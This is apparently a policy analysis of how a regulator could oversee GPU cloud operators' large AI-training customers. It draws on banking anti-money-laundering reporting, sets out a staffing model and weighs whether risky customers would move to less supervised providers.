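A small GPU cloud can collect the same billing records as a hyperscaler, but it has much less money for compliance. A cloud that rents out 1,000 H100s all year at $2 an hour each would bring in about $17.5 million, and three compliance employees costing $200,000 each would take 3.4% of that. CoreWeave expects annualized revenue of at least $20 billion by the end of 2026, so it could employ 100 such people for 0.1% of its revenue.

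Hyperscalers also have security teams, sanctions lawyers and experience with audits. Many neoclouds are only a few years old, and SemiAnalysis found worrying security problems among them. But large companies do not always have mature compliance programs. Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, announced only in late 2026 that it would create a chief compliance officer position, according to TechRadar.

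Small clouds could hire a specialist to check customers' identities, much as small banks do. They would find it harder to buy the judgment needed to recognize a suspicious customer, or the financial strength to refuse one that provides half their revenue. A regulator should therefore give them simple forms and do more of the analysis itself.

### Lessons from anti-money-laundering rules

Banking shows that thousands of companies can identify their customers and report to one authority, but also that the authority can easily end up with more reports than anyone can use. In fiscal year 2023, American financial institutions sent the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions. That was about 85,000 reports for each of FinCEN's roughly 300 employees.

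Law enforcement looks at only a small fraction of the reports banks file. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2024 that investigators had accessed about 5% of the cash reports filed over the previous ten years. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of suspicious activity reports. An unused report may still have value, since an investigator may need it years later. But banks have good reason to report too much, because they risk a penalty for failing to report a criminal and almost never for reporting an innocent customer.

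A sensible threshold would greatly reduce the number of compute reports. At the end of 2025, hyperscalers were renting out at most about 9.5 million H100-equivalents, and everyone else owned 5.8 million. If operators reported only customers with at least 1,000 H100-equivalents, they would report at most about 15,300 customers at any one time, not counting duplicates for chips that one cloud rents from another. Ten people could, between them, spend an hour a year on each customer.

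Several parts of the banking system would carry over well. Standard forms would let a regulator add up one developer's use across many clouds. Size thresholds would exempt ordinary customers, but they would need to apply to a customer's total use across providers so that nobody could avoid them by splitting rentals. Independent auditors could check whether an operator followed its own procedures.

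The system of examiners would be much harder to copy. FinCEN relies on banking regulators and other agencies to inspect most of the companies that report to it. These agencies employ thousands of people who already visit banks for other reasons, but no such workforce visits GPU clouds. Banks can also learn what suspicious behavior looks like from decades of criminal cases, while compute providers have very few examples of someone secretly training a dangerous model.

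It also helps supervisors that banks need each other. A bank that ignores the rules may lose the larger banks that process its international payments. Chip suppliers have similar leverage over neoclouds, and Nvidia has used it. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to get at least 51% of their revenue from outside China. But suppliers can use this leverage less often, because a cloud company may not need new chips for a year or two, while a bank makes payments every day.

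### A two-tier system and its staff

A regulator could supervise the largest operators closely and ask the rest only to register and send simple reports. Suppose it starts with 10 large operators and 200 small ones, roughly the number of providers on SemiAnalysis's list. Six full-time employees supervise each large operator. Each small operator takes four days of paperwork a year, and inspectors visit a random 10% of them annually, with each inspection taking 60 working days in total, including preparation and the report. If an employee works 200 days a year,

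staff = 6 × large operators + (4 + 0.1 × 60) × small operators ÷ 200

The table shows what happens when the total number of operators doubles from 210 to 420.

| Case | Large operators | Small operators | Staff for large | Staff for small | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 200 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| All the new operators are small | 10 | 410 | 60 | about 21 | about 81 |
| Both groups double | 20 | 400 | 120 | 20 | 140 |

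These totals leave out managers, lawyers and support staff, and the assumptions about working time are guesses. The pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. Doubling the number of operators adds about 15% to the staff needed if all the new ones are small, but doubles it if the number of large operators also doubles.

Staff numbers are low in this example mainly because inspectors visit each small operator only once every ten years on average. A visit has about a 2.5% chance of starting during any particular 90-day training run. If inspectors visited every small operator once a year, the starting total would rise from 70 staff to 124, and to 191 if 210 more small operators appeared. Even then, three out of four 90-day runs would finish without a visit.

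Random visits are therefore a poor way to catch a single run in progress. They are better at encouraging operators to keep honest records that investigators can use later. To catch a run while it is happening, the regulator would need prompt reports of large new customers, and would have to base most of its inspections on those reports, tips and unexplained chip purchases.

### Can monitoring keep pace?

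Some argue that monitoring can keep pace because most compute will stay with a few companies. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI held about 78% of AI compute at the end of 2025, and only about seven companies could match the largest training runs. New clouds must also get advanced chips from very few suppliers, so the regulator can learn about these clouds before they open. On this view, hundreds more operators would mean more paperwork and a few more staff for the regulator, but not many more places to train a frontier model.

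The opposing argument is that the customers who matter most won't be spread evenly. A developer with something to hide will look for the least supervised operator, so watching 78% of compute may reveal much less than 78% of the dangerous work. If supervised operators hold a share *C* of compute, and a fraction *m* of the risky customers who would have used them move elsewhere, then

share of risky work under supervision = C × (1 − m)

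If *C* were 78% and half of the supervised companies' risky customers moved to unsupervised companies, the regulator would see 39% of the risky work. If 90% moved, it would see about 8%. Supervising more large companies would help very little if risky customers kept moving to the companies still unsupervised.

There is good evidence that some customers will pay much higher prices or use smugglers to get around a ban. Udinmwen reports that a rack of Nvidia chips costing about $600,000 abroad sells for about $2.8 million in China. Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with more than $100 million in transactions. Other customers rent access to chips instead. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes a statement by Senator Tim Scott citing reports that Chinese developers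 use advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

But those buyers were avoiding rules that cut them off from the chips altogether. A developer that only had to report its training run would have much less reason to move, particularly if moving meant slower chips, weaker security or a long wait for capacity. Anthropic seems to have made its deals with neoclouds to get more compute, not to avoid supervision. The evidence from China is therefore a good guide to how determined customers respond to a ban, but it probably overstates how many ordinary developers would move to avoid a reporting rule.

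The size of the job also limits which clusters a developer can use. So few clusters can handle a frontier training run that a regulator could watch all of them, so the first argument is clearly stronger there. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, or for modifying an open-weight model, a risky customer could choose among many small clouds, and the second argument is much more convincing. Ignoring small operators would be a mistake even if they held only a few percent of the world's compute.

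Tracking customers that a supervised provider had refused or questioned would give better evidence. A high coverage share would be reassuring if most of them gave up or answered the questions, but not if they soon appeared at smaller clouds. No single provider can see what these customers do next, but a regulator could if every large operator reported its refusals.

The November rule may provide a first test of whether risky users go wherever supervision is weakest. If BIS refuses a license to a data center that already serves Chinese companies, those customers could stop using American chips, or spread out among operators that each stay below the limit of about 758 H100s. A sudden increase in Chinese customers renting just under that limit would be strong evidence that risky users do move this way, but BIS would notice it only by asking operators about customers below the limit.
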